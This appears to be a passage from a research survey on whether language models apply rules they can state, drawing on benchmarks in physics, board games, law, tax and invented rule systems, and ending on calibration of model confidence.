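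| Sample | Formula that fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | *F* ∝ [sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | *F* ∝ cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | *F* ∝ cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

None of these formulas contains both masses, and three leave out distance, which would make the force the same however far the planet was from its sun. The search could find the right answer, because it recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers ran it on the oracle's predictions.

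Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The network clearly fails to recover Newton's law, but it is less certain that it uses five different laws. All five samples came from a single trained network's predictions for the same set of test systems. A program that searches for formulas will return one even if no simple formula fits, so the five formulas may differ only because the network's predictions are erratic.

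Even someone who knew Newton's laws perfectly might struggle with this task. The simulated planets are far lighter than their suns and don't pull on one another, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path. Someone who saw only the path could not work out the mass, so they could not calculate the force.

The researchers partly dealt with this problem by including two of the true forces from each test system in the training data. The masses don't change, so one known force is enough to work out the others from the distances. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. This time the formula was *F* ∝ *m*₁ / *e*^*r*. This force weakens with distance, but at the wrong rate. When the distance grows from 10 to 20, Newton's force falls to a quarter of its value, while this one falls to less than a 20,000th.

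The orbit network can't misstate a law, because it produces only numbers. The experiment also doesn't show that the network misapplied Newton's law, since there is no evidence that it ever learned that law. The result is instead a reason not to infer from accurate predictions alone that a network has learned the law behind them. The network may still have learned some other regularity, perhaps one closer to Kepler's geometry, which the search for a force law would not reveal.

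As Vafa and colleagues note, an earlier experiment by Lemos and colleagues (2023) did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits. That network had Newton's laws of motion built into its design. The data can therefore be enough for a network to find the law if it starts with the right structure.

### Legal moves without the full board

The same researchers ran their probe on Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games. The transformer's top choice for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time. If it chose those moves by keeping track of the board, on a new task it should treat two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board and differently when they lead to different boards.

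It did so only moderately well. On scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. It had the most trouble telling boards apart when they allowed the same next moves. In a related test with Mamba, another kind of network, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still gave the correct set of legal moves. The networks seem to have kept enough information about the board to choose a legal move but lost some of the rest.

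The probe's two scores do not capture everything useful that the trained transformer learned about the board, though. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 on the first measure, the same as the trained one, and 0.84 on the second, which was better. Yet training on games helped when Vafa and colleagues gave the networks new questions about the board. The trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

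For chess, then, a high rate of legal moves is good evidence that a model follows the rules for moving but weaker evidence that it has an accurate record of the whole position. An error in that record that doesn't affect which moves are legal would go unnoticed until a later question depended on it.

### Orbits and general language models

The orbit network had not been trained on text about physics, so Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three general models that had been trained on large amounts of it: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models from 2025. Each model received a planet's path in five simulated solar systems, with 450 positions per system. The prompt gave the force at ten of these positions, labelled only as an "outcome", and the model had to predict the outcome at the rest.

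Newton's law makes this fairly easy. The masses stay the same within a system, so the force is *k*/*r*² for some constant *k*, and one known outcome is enough to find *k*. In the published prompt, the sun is at the origin, and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01).

1. The squared distance is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728.3.
2. Multiplying this by the outcome gives *k* ≈ 0.0212.
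3. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5.
4. The missing outcome is therefore 0.0212 / 656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' predictions were poor. The formulas that fitted them were simpler than the orbit network's, but Vafa and colleagues caution that differences in the set-up, such as the small number of solar systems, may explain this.

All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law of gravity, but they weren't asked for it or told that the outcomes were forces. A model could therefore have failed because it didn't recognise that the law applied. It could also have recognised the law but made arithmetic mistakes or tried to avoid doing hundreds of calculations. Only the arithmetic mistakes would clearly count as misapplying a rule. If the models had been told that the outcomes were forces, they wouldn't have had to work out which rule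 applied.

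## Law and tax: reciting a provision and applying it

Working out which rule applies is a large part of legal work. A legal rule may have exceptions elsewhere in the statute, and legislatures and courts keep changing the rules. US tax law fills hundreds of thousands of pages of statutes, cases and official guidance, according to *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2026).

Which rule applies also depends on the date and the place. California and New York often have different rules on the same point. When a law changes, a transitional provision may let some companies keep their previous treatment, so two companies with identical accounts can have different legal status in the same year. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) examines how dates affect such decisions, using records from 1,677 listed Korean companies. The records include each company's status before 2015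 and its later revenue and assets.

Some legal rules also require judgement. Two competent lawyers can disagree about whether a driver took reasonable care without either misapplying the rule. Researchers who want to count errors therefore mostly choose questions with a single right answer.

### Stating a rule and reaching the outcome

American lawyers often divide a legal problem into four steps: spot the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, tested these steps separately and added two other legal skills. Their 162 tasks fall into six types:

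- **Issue-spotting:** Decide whether a post on a legal advice forum raises a question about, say, welfare benefits.
- **Rule-recall:** State a rule from memory, such as the four requirements for a class action in US federal courts.
- **Rule-application:** Explain how a given rule applies to a set of facts.
- **Rule-conclusion:** Give only the outcome under a given rule.
- **Interpretation:** Say what a legal text does, such as whether a contract clause lets one party audit the other's books.
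- **Rhetorical understanding:** Analyse a legal argument, for example by deciding whether a sentence in a court's opinion defines a term.

A grader with legal training checked the explanations in the rule-application tasks for errors and for actual reasoning. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, of the study's three commercial models, all of which have long since been replaced.

| Model | Rule recalled | Outcome correct | Explanation free of errors | Explanation contains reasoning |
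|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.2 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.3 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude 1 | 57.7 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

All three models reached the right outcome much more often than they recalled a rule. The design of the tasks may partly explain why this looks like the reverse of the potemkin results, where models defined 94% of the concepts but often misused them. The outcome tasks supplied the rule, and many had only two possible answers. Some of the recall tasks asked for the exact citation of a case, which is more like remembering a date than understanding a principle.

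The gap between the outcome and explanation scores is more informative because both come from the same tasks, although the scoring methods differ. It suggests that models often reached the right outcome for a wrong reason. One task concerned lawsuits that a US federal court can hear only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. In one case, Sophia from Nebraska sued Ava from Washington for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the sum was too small for the court to hear the case. But it also said that the parties failed the other condition because they were from different states, which is what the condition requires. If Sophia had sued for $340,000, the same mistake would have led to the wrong outcome.

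Because each task tests only one step, the benchmark can't show how often a model recalls a rule correctly but then misapplies it.

### Baggage fees, basketball and tax

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) put all the rules in the prompt, so models didn't have to remember them. The 95 rules came from American Airlines' baggage policy, the agreement governing player contracts and trades in NBA basketball, and US tax forms. In 816 problems at three levels of difficulty, a model had to calculate what a passenger owed, decide whether proposed signings and trades were allowed, or work out a household's income tax.

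The researchers measured what share of the necessary rules a model used, what share of those it applied correctly, and whether its final answer was right. They call the first measure "recall", but it does not refer to memory. The table shows results for two of the six models, using prompts without a worked example. o1-preview was the only reasoning model among the six.

| Problems | Model | Necessary rules used | Applied correctly | Final answer right |
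|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage, easiest | GPT-4o | 61.6% | 86.2% | 2% |
| Baggage, easiest | o1-preview | 88.8% | 96.8% | 54% |
| Baggage, hardest | GPT-4o | 54.8% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Baggage, hardest | o1-preview | 85.5% | 95.8% | 21% |
| Tax, easiest | GPT-4o | 100% | 96.5% | 42% |
| Tax, easiest | o1-preview | 100% | 99.2% | 72% |
| Tax, hardest | GPT-4o | 90.8% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Tax, hardest | o1-preview | 97.6% | 91.4% | 19% |

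On the easiest tax problems, GPT-4o used every necessary rule and applied 96.5% of them correctly, yet it got most of the answers wrong. A single mistake usually makes the final figure wrong.

Even on the easiest basketball problems, GPT-4o and o1-preview used only about half of the relevant rules, but they still got 40% and 44% of the answers right. A model can correctly say that a trade is allowed without checking every rule that might forbid it.

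Zhou and colleagues describe three kinds of error. Models overlooked rules, especially those that apply only under certain conditions, such as a fee for oversized bags. They also confused similar rules. In one example, a basketball team's payroll was below the league's salary cap, so the team could offer a new player a first-year salary of about $8.0 million under one exception to the cap. The model instead applied the exception for richer teams, which allows about $12.8 million. Finally, models made arithmetic mistakes. One model multiplied $146,144 by 0.24 and got $35,094.56, which is $20 too much.

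A baggage-fee problem shows where such errors can occur. A passenger checks a 98-pound bag measuring 36 × 14 × 14 inches. The measurements and surcharges come from a published example, but the $45 basic fee is an assumption.

1. **Size.** 36 + 14 + 14 = 64 inches, which is over the limit of 62, so the oversize fee is $30. A model that overlooks the size limit leaves this fee out.
2. **Weight.** 98 pounds is over 70, so the overweight fee is $200. A model that confuses two rows of the fee table picks the wrong amount.
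3. **Combination.** Only the higher of the two fees applies, which is $200. The model in the example overlooked this rule and added them to get $230.
4. **Total.** $45 + $200 = $245. An arithmetic mistake can enter here or in step 1.

With the mistake in step 3, the passenger would pay $275. But a model that forgot the oversize fee altogether would still get the correct total of $245, because the overweight fee is higher. The wrong total also doesn't show whether the model missed the rule about the higher fee or misapplied it.

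Arithmetic errors explain only part of the failures. With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 44% of the easiest baggage problems when it wrote a program to do the calculation, compared with 32% when it did not. The programs still left out rules or applied them wrongly.

Irrelevant rules also lowered accuracy. It fell sharply when Zhou and colleagues added tax forms filled with zeros, which could not affect the result. Adding the same amount of meaningless text made little difference, so the extra length was not the main problem.

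### Tax returns and tax research in 2026

Companies with an interest in the results run many of the tax tests. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), from the tax-software company Column Tax, gave the leading models of mid-2025 all the information needed for 51 fairly simple federal returns. The models got fewer than a third of the returns right. They used the wrong tax tables, miscalculated and misjudged who was eligible for tax benefits.

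*TaxLab* is an independent test of newer models from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. It has 55 invented taxpayers and a program of 3,142 tax rules that produces the correct return for each. An accountant checked the rules and the returns. Each model can consult official guidance and fill in a workbook, but it has to ask a simulated taxpayer for some of the facts.

Of the nine models, Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most returns correctly, getting every checked field right on 64.0% of them. Claude Fable 5.1 got 91.9% of individual fields right and the final result right on 81.8% of returns. Both models did far better than GPT-4o did on Zhou and colleagues' hardest problems, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

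The best models' remaining errors were concentrated in a few subjects, so they got many more returns entirely correct than they would have if the errors had been random. With 8.1% of fields wrong at random, a return with 20 checked fields would be entirely correct only about 18% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was 5.2 times its average. That deduction depends on an earlier result, since only expenses above 7.5% of adjusted gross income count. A cluster of errors could mean that a model has a particular rule wrong, or that one early mistake has carried over into several fields.

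Access to official documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points, equivalent to four of the 55 cases, so missing knowledge caused some of its errors. Others may come from failing to ask the taxpayer a necessary question rather than from misapplying a rule. The paper is still under review, and DAPLab has not yet released the cases.

Results are similar for research questions about corporate tax. In *Tax Agent Bench*, from the evaluation company Vals AI, models answered 193 questions using search tools and a calculator. As of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score, 77.64%, but only 49.22% of its answers met every requirement in the experts' marking scheme. Calculation was the easiest of the six categories, with a top score of 87.97%. The top score was 81.29% for finding rules and their sources, and 71.08% for disputes and procedure,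 where a model must decide which rulings apply. With a calculator available, arithmetic no longer seems to be the main difficulty. However, another model graded the answers, and an answer could lose all its marks by omitting one essential point.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports much lower figures. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts at 50 professional tax assignments. To pass, a model had to earn at least 95% of the marks, and the assignments included finding problems that the client had overlooked, so the pass rate is a poor measure of how often the models get a rule wrong. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that models need improvement, because it sells data and evaluations to AI developers.

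### Old law and other states' law

A model can quote a tax provision word for word and still calculate the wrong tax. One question in *DeonticBench* (2026), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, concerns a married couple with a joint taxable income of $42,876 in 2017. Section 1(a) of the US tax code sets the tax at $5,535 plus 28% of income over $36,900 for couples with an income up to $89,150:

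$5,535 + 0.28 × ($42,876 − $36,900) ≈ $7,208.

This is the right answer under the text the benchmark supplies, but a real couple would have owed about $5,499. The rates and amounts in section 1(a) date from 1993, and other parts of section 1 lowered the rates and raised the amounts with inflation. Someone who remembers only section 1(a) can quote it correctly but would apply outdated rates and amounts.

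Programs that supply the answers can also have faulty rules. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the reference program for this question checks only the upper limit of some tax brackets, so it also places the couple in two higher brackets, where the formulas give about $5,820 and $964. The stored answer is still correct because the benchmark asked only whether $7,208 followed from the facts. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes a related problem in which researchers found three discrepancies in tax calculations only when they compared results across several years.

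Clear published examples of a current model stating last year's law, or another state's, are hard to find. A Vals AI question about partnership tax comes close. Some states let a partnership pay tax on its partners' income and give each partner a credit against their own state tax. Vals AI asked whether New York and California refund any credit left over in 2025. New York does, while California lets the partner use it in later years.

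Twelve of the 18 models scored zero on this question. Eleven of them failed the same essential check, on how New York treats a partner with credits from more than one partnership. According to Vals AI's published sample answer, the credits are added together. But the question did not mention this situation, so a model might have failed by omitting the rule, not misstating it. GPT-5.5 passed the essential checks and was right about refunds in both states, but it missed the governing statutes and the California claim form.

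Rules about US food benefits also vary and change often. In the June 2026 version of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% of questions about these rules correctly. Vals AI concluded that how a model used its search tools mattered more than what it already knew.

### Professors who preferred the models' answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can do more than recite law. Sixteen US professors of contract law wrote questions like those students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40 of the questions. The professors and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, wrote short answers. Both systems were among the best available in August 2025, and NotebookLM could consult the course textbook. The professors then compared pairs of answers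 without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student.

Professors preferred the model's answer to a colleague's in 75.33% of comparisons. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. The share of answers flagged ranged from 1% to almost 40% across individual professors, so the models did about as well on this measure as the best professors.

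This advantage also held when the models had to apply the law. Gemini won 74.24% of the comparisons on questions that set out a short story and asked how the law applied to it, slightly less than the 77.17% it won on questions about what a case or statute said. If the models had only been reciting rules, the difference would probably have been larger.

The professors chose the answers they preferred rather than marking them right or wrong. They tended to prefer longer answers, but length and other features of the writing explained only part of the models' advantage. NotebookLM did not clearly benefit from having the textbook, even on questions the book answered. This suggests Gemini had already learned the material, which is plausible for a standard first-year course.

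Models may also find things in tax law that specialists have missed. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, one model came up with an apparently new strategy for reducing tax. A model can find a strategy that works and still make mistakes on ordinary returns, because a researcher can discard its failed suggestions but a taxpayer needs every line to be correct.

### Why a good explanation may not lead to the right figure

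An explanation can be useful even if it leaves out a minor exception. A tax calculation leaves less room for error, since the result of one rule is often the starting point for the next. *Law And Order* (2026), which describes a system for turning tax forms into programs, observes that individual calculations are often simple but that errors spread through the form. The system's designers check each cell separately because a wrong total doesn't show where the mistake began.

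A question about a doctrine, such as when a contract is binding, also identifies the relevant subject, whereas a set of financial records doesn't show which provisions matter. In an example from *RuleTrek* (2026), a model working from the original sources never found a rule requiring it to offset certain amounts against each other first. It checked its output but still reported the wrong tax, $16,564. Another version of the test supplied a map of how the rules depend on one another, which led to the missing rule.

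Many textbooks and lectures explain the main doctrines of contract law, but few texts work through the particular combination of tax provisions that applies to one household in one year. The professors' questions were therefore probably closer to the models' training data, although Salinas and colleagues did not test this.

These differences could explain why models do better with the professors than on complete tax returns, but the studies also used different models, subjects and marking standards. A better test would have the same model explain a set of provisions and then calculate the result for several new taxpayers. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a benchmark on Chinese tax, tests both recitation of the law and tax calculation. However, it scores recitation by how closely the wording matches a reference text and calculation by the share of correct answers, so the difference between the two scores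 does not measure the gap between reciting the law and applying it.

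## Why a model can have the facts and lack the rule

A model may learn a rule only if its training text shows the rule in use often enough. It would then learn some rules and miss others, as may have happened with contract law and tax. Alternatively, a model might learn a narrower rule that covers only the usual cases. It might also know the right rule but fail to pick it out from many others, or pick it out and then apply it unreliably.

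### Tracing answers back to the training text

A model can learn the year a library opened from one sentence that states it. No text lists every possible subtraction, so a model that can subtract must have learned how from something other than a list of answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for that source by studying two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

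The direct way to measure a document's effect on an answer is to delete the document, train the model again and compare the results. Nobody could do this for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of *x* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

Here *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer, *L*(*x*) is the training penalty on document *x*, and ∇ is the slope with respect to each of the network's adjustable numbers. *H* describes how sharply the total penalty curves, which determines how far those numbers would move if the document counted for slightly more in training. A document scores high if the same small change to the network makes both the document and the answer more likely.

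Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents sampled from the text both models had trained on. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. Each reasoning question asked for the slope of a line through two points, the value of *x* in a simple equation, or the result of a two-step calculation such as (7 − 4) × 7.

The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. For 13 of the 20 two-step calculations, the researchers found at least one of the steps in a document outside the top 500, so a lack of calculations in the sample doesn't fully explain the low reasoning figures.

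The highly ranked documents often showed how to calculate a slope. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents that did this with a formula or code. One was a short JavaScript function that divides *y*₂ − *y*₁ by *x*₂ − *x*₁. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents.

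This supports the idea that models learn facts and procedures from different kinds of text. It doesn't support the claim that a fact takes one sentence to learn and a rule takes thousands of examples, since the slope formula is a rule stated in a single line. For the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly bigger share of total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, though they warn that this result could be noise.

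The study also can't show why a model lacks a rule, because the researchers chose kinds of problems that the models got right at least 80% of the time. A more direct test would apply the method to a rule that a model gets wrong, such as how to compare 9.9 with 9.11. It would probably find few influential documents that show the right procedure, or many that show a different one, such as how to order software versions.

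The researchers sampled only a small part of the training text, so they could have missed rare documents that contained the answers. They think this is unlikely because the calculations they did find had little influence. They also studied only pre-training, whereas recent reasoning models may get many of their procedures from post-training.

### The usual case and the altered rule

A model that learns a procedure from examples may learn only the version those examples use. Almost all written arithmetic is in base ten, for instance, so a model could learn to add in base ten without learning the general method, which works in any base.

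In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 36 and 58:

1. Six plus eight is fourteen, which is one nine and five left over. Write 5 and carry 1.
2. Three plus five plus the carried 1 is nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 105.

In base ten, the same digits give 94. Someone who understands carrying can switch bases just by changing the point at which they carry. Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal table of last digits, which Lindsey and colleagues traced, would not help in the other base, because 6 and 8 no longer give a sum that ends in 4 there.

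*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on altered tasks of this kind, including arithmetic in bases other than 10 and chess with a different starting position. It covered 11 tasks and models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did substantially worse on the altered versions than on the familiar ones, whether or not the prompt told them to reason step by step, though they usually still did better than chance.

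The experiment included a separate check of whether a model had understood the change. In base nine, for example, the model might have to say which number follows 8. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the altered tasks, so misreading the instructions doesn't fully explain its errors. According to the survey, the models often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer easily.

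However, a drop in accuracy does not prove that the model lacks the general rule. Most people who understand number bases would also make more mistakes in base nine, because they have had little practice with it. The wrong answers would be more informative. A model that gives 94 has added in base ten, while one that gives 106 has probably used the right method and made a small mistake.

These models are now more than three years old, and reasoning has since improved performance, at least in chess. At moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the near-familiar positions but still made some in the random ones. It was therefore not limited to memorised positions, but it did not apply the rules equally well everywhere.

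### Finding the right rule among many

In most tests, a wrong answer could mean that the model doesn't know the rule or that it overlooked it. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removes the first possibility by putting invented rules in the prompt. Its benchmark, RuleWorld, has 4.94 million rules about imaginary creatures. The rules defy common sense, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

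One question asks how many muddy livers a medium duck has after a huge cat believes it. The answer takes four steps:

1. A creature that another creature believes will enter the royal court, so the duck goes there.
2. A creature in the royal court becomes severely depressed.
3. A severely depressed creature gets 2 eternal souls.
4. A medium duck starts with 10 muddy livers and gets 3 more for each soul it gains. The answer is 10 + 2 × 3 = 16.

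The question doesn't mention the royal court or the souls. A model can't identify the rule about depression as relevant until it has worked out where the duck is, so it has to search the list again after each step.

The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy with the rules written in formal logic. The prompt told it to think step by step.

| Rules in the prompt | One rule needed | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
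|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 73% | 33% | 31% |
| 500 | 98% | 62% | 32% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 53% | 31.5% | 21.5% |

If a four-step question were no harder than several single-rule questions in a row, GPT-5.5 should have got about 90% of the four-step questions right. It had far more trouble when one result determined which rule to look for next than when a question had independent parts. On questions with independent parts, which required between two and eight rules, it averaged 94% with 100 rules in the prompt and 86% with 1,000, so the number of rules needed was not the main difficulty.

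The pattern was less regular when the rules were in ordinary English. Given 100 rules, GPT-5.5 got 70% of the two-step questions right, 90% of the three-step ones and 60% of the four-step ones. Its average on these questions fell from 73% to 47% when the number of rules rose to 1,000. The test design includes only 50 questions of each kind, so differences of about ten points could be chance. With 1,000 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than GPT-5.5 on the multi-step questions, getting 51% right in formal logic and 64% in English.

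Some of the errors may not be errors. In the duck example, the third rule says that the duck "gets" souls, while the fourth applies when a creature "gains" one. One model treated the two words as different, so it did not apply the fourth rule and answered 10. Yu and colleagues count this as a mistake, but the reading is defensible, especially in formal logic, where "Get" and "Gain" are separate symbols. The fourth rule also mentions only one soul, so applying it twice for two souls requires an assumption. At least one standard pattern for the four-step questions ends with a rule of this type, so the marking may account for part of the fall on longer chains.

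One clearer mistake involves a fox in a "celestial garden" that starts with 7 ashen frosts and should lose 6 of them through a chain of effects. A model found the rule that gives the fox its 7 frosts but didn't follow the chain that removes 6.

To separate finding a rule from applying it, the researchers gave three other models only the rules that each question needed. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-32B then averaged between 74% and 90%, depending on the model and whether the rules were in logic or English. With 1,000 rules in formal logic, their published scores average 66%, 67% and 46%, so the irrelevant rules caused many of the errors. But the models still lost between a tenth and a quarter of the marks when they had only the rules they needed.

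Yu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search the rules again before each step. With 1,000 rules, its average rose from 30% to 85%. This fits the view that selecting the right rules was the main obstacle, but training on about 111,000 questions of the same kinds could also have made the model better at applying the rules or taught it that the benchmark treats "get" and "gain" as the same. The model had not just memorised its training rules, since it scored 50% with 10,000 rules it had never seen, compared with 57% with familiar ones.

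### When a plan doesn't help

In the hint experiment by Li and colleagues, a list of relevant facts helped models more than a plan for solving the problem on most sets of questions. This seems at first to contradict the idea that models have the facts but lack the rules. If that were generally true, the plan should help more.

The type of question explains part of this. Many of the sets mainly test knowledge, so a missing fact is the likeliest reason for a wrong answer. On GSM8K, a set of elementary arithmetic problems that need few outside facts, plans were more than twice as useful, with a score of 5.14 compared with 2.15 for facts. (The score is the share of the original errors that the hint removed, averaged over many models.)

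The results on high school mathematics are harder to explain in this way. On the hardest of these sets, factual hints scored 4.52 and plans only 1.33. But GPT-4 wrote the factual hints from the worked solution, so besides supplying missing knowledge, they indicated which facts the problem needed. In RuleWorld's terms, this did part of the selecting for the model. Li and colleagues mixed in irrelevant facts and shuffled the order so that it would not reveal the plan, but the model still had far fewer facts to choose from than it had learned.

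The model must also carry out each step of a plan. Li and colleagues found that both kinds of hint helped more as Llama models grew from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, but the benefit from facts grew faster. They suggest that using a procedure depends more on abilities the model already has. If so, writing the rule into the prompt will do little for a model that can't reliably follow it.

### Competence and performance

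The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. People who lose track of a long sentence when they are tired still know the grammar.

A language model has competence with a rule if its network contains a procedure that gives the right result across the full range of cases. Its performance also depends on the prompt, the reasoning effort and the partly random choice of each token, so a model could have this competence and still break the rule.

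In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) measured how reliably models apply rules they are given. They gave four models the complete rules of 35 games, written in a logic language designed for game-playing programs. In the simplest task, a model received the current state and the players' moves and had to list every fact about the next state. Overlap in the table is the number of facts in both the model's list and the correct one, divided by the number in either.

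| Model | Average overlap | States entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.995 | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.977 | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.975 | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.823 | 31.3% |

The overlap scores overstate how well the models do, because most of a board stays the same from one turn to the next. If the list covers all 64 squares of a chessboard, a model that copied the old position without making the move would still score about 0.94. Llama 3.3 scored 0.973 in chess but got only 15% of the positions entirely right.

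Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is much harder to explain without competence. It can't have memorised the next states of 35 different games, and it got at least 85% of them entirely right in 34 of the games. But a success rate of 95.6% per turn is too low for a long game. If mistakes were independent, the model would get through ten turns without one only about 64% of the time (0.956¹⁰). Accuracy did fall as the number of turns increased. Some of the mistakes that Świechowski and colleagues found across the models look like slips, such as superfluous facts and syntax errors, but the invented rules do not.

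A defender of a model can excuse any mistake by blaming performance rather than competence. The claim that a model "really" knows a rule is empty unless it predicts something that would be false if the model lacked the rule.

A model that lacks a rule, or has it wrong, should make errors in one kind of case, including short and simple ones, and should keep giving the same wrong answer. Slips should vary when the same question is repeated and become more common as a task gets longer. Almost all of Qwen-Plus's illegal moves in Ludo overshot the finish, so they look more like the result of a missing rule than like slips.

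If a model is competent, its errors should also disappear when conditions improve, even if the help doesn't contain the rule. A worked example can't test this because it contains the rule, but more reasoning effort can, because it adds no outside information. Moderate effort was enough to eliminate GPT-5's illegal moves in near-familiar positions, so the model must already have had the rules that those positions required. It may have followed them mainly by recalling them as sentences and checking each move against them, which is slower than skilled play.

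Errors that persist despite the extra help are weaker evidence about whether the model has the rule. The model may lack it, or the help may have been insufficient. Either could explain why GPT-5 still has trouble with check in random positions.

A model can also get the right answers from memory without knowing the rule, so the test cases should make memory useless or misleading. Base-nine arithmetic is one such test. Świechowski and colleagues created another by replacing the names in their games with neutral words, such as "chair" and "forest", or with random strings. A model that learned how a rook moves by reading about chess gains nothing from that knowledge if the rules call the piece a chair.

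The most direct evidence would come from inside the network. For example, in Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with the journal *Polymer*, replacing one arithmetic feature with another changed the answer as the traced method predicted. If researchers found such a mechanism for a rule and saw it fail to activate in the cases the model gets wrong, they would have good evidence that the model has the rule but doesn't use it. So far, this kind of tracing works on only a minority of prompts.

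### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations can be true of the same model, even if they are alternatives for a particular error. The first two fit together especially well, because a model would likely learn a narrow rule if its training text demonstrated a procedure mainly in ordinary cases. In chess, the rule about check is a likely example, since it hardly ever matters in the well-known openings.

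A single answer can fail at both selection and execution, because they are different stages. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models overlooked many of the relevant basketball rules, which is mostly a failure of selection, whereas GPT-4o's errors on the easiest tax problems suggest a failure of execution. Zhang's architectural explanation is that networks of this type can't learn general procedures at all. This is harder to combine with the other explanations, because it implies that the models have no underlying competence that better conditions could reveal.

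A model can fall between lacking a rule and executing it badly, and this may be common. It can have a narrow version of the rule that works almost automatically and a general version that works only when it reasons at length. With little reasoning, such a model would add well in base ten and badly in base nine. Whether it "has" the rule for addition depends on which version we mean and how much time it has to reason.

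Different causes of error call for different fixes. Putting a rulebook in the prompt can help a model that hasn't learned what the rule says, but a longer rulebook may make things worse for one that has trouble selecting the rule that applies. If a model applies rules unreliably, more reasoning or a program that checks each step is likely to help more. When GPT-4o had images of the Pax Renaissance rulebook, it found the right rule for most of the questions it got wrong, so a better search would have helped little.

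## Whether models notice that they have a rule wrong

Rulebooks, checking programs and extra reasoning take time or money. A model that could detect when it was likely to get a rule wrong could use them only in those cases, or at least warn the user. To test for this ability, researchers ask models how confident they are and compare their stated confidence with how often they are right.

### Confidence and accuracy

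Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. If it gets nine of the 90% answers and six of the 60% answers right, it is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gets only seven of the 90% answers right, it is overconfident on them by 20 points. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all the answers, which here is (10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0) / 20 = 0.1.

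Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence may not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 15 of the 20 questions right and gives 75% confidence every time has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help identify the five mistakes. Researchers also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always gives 75% scores 0.5, the same as assigning confidence at random. The model that used 90% and 60%, also perfectly calibrated, scores 0.7.

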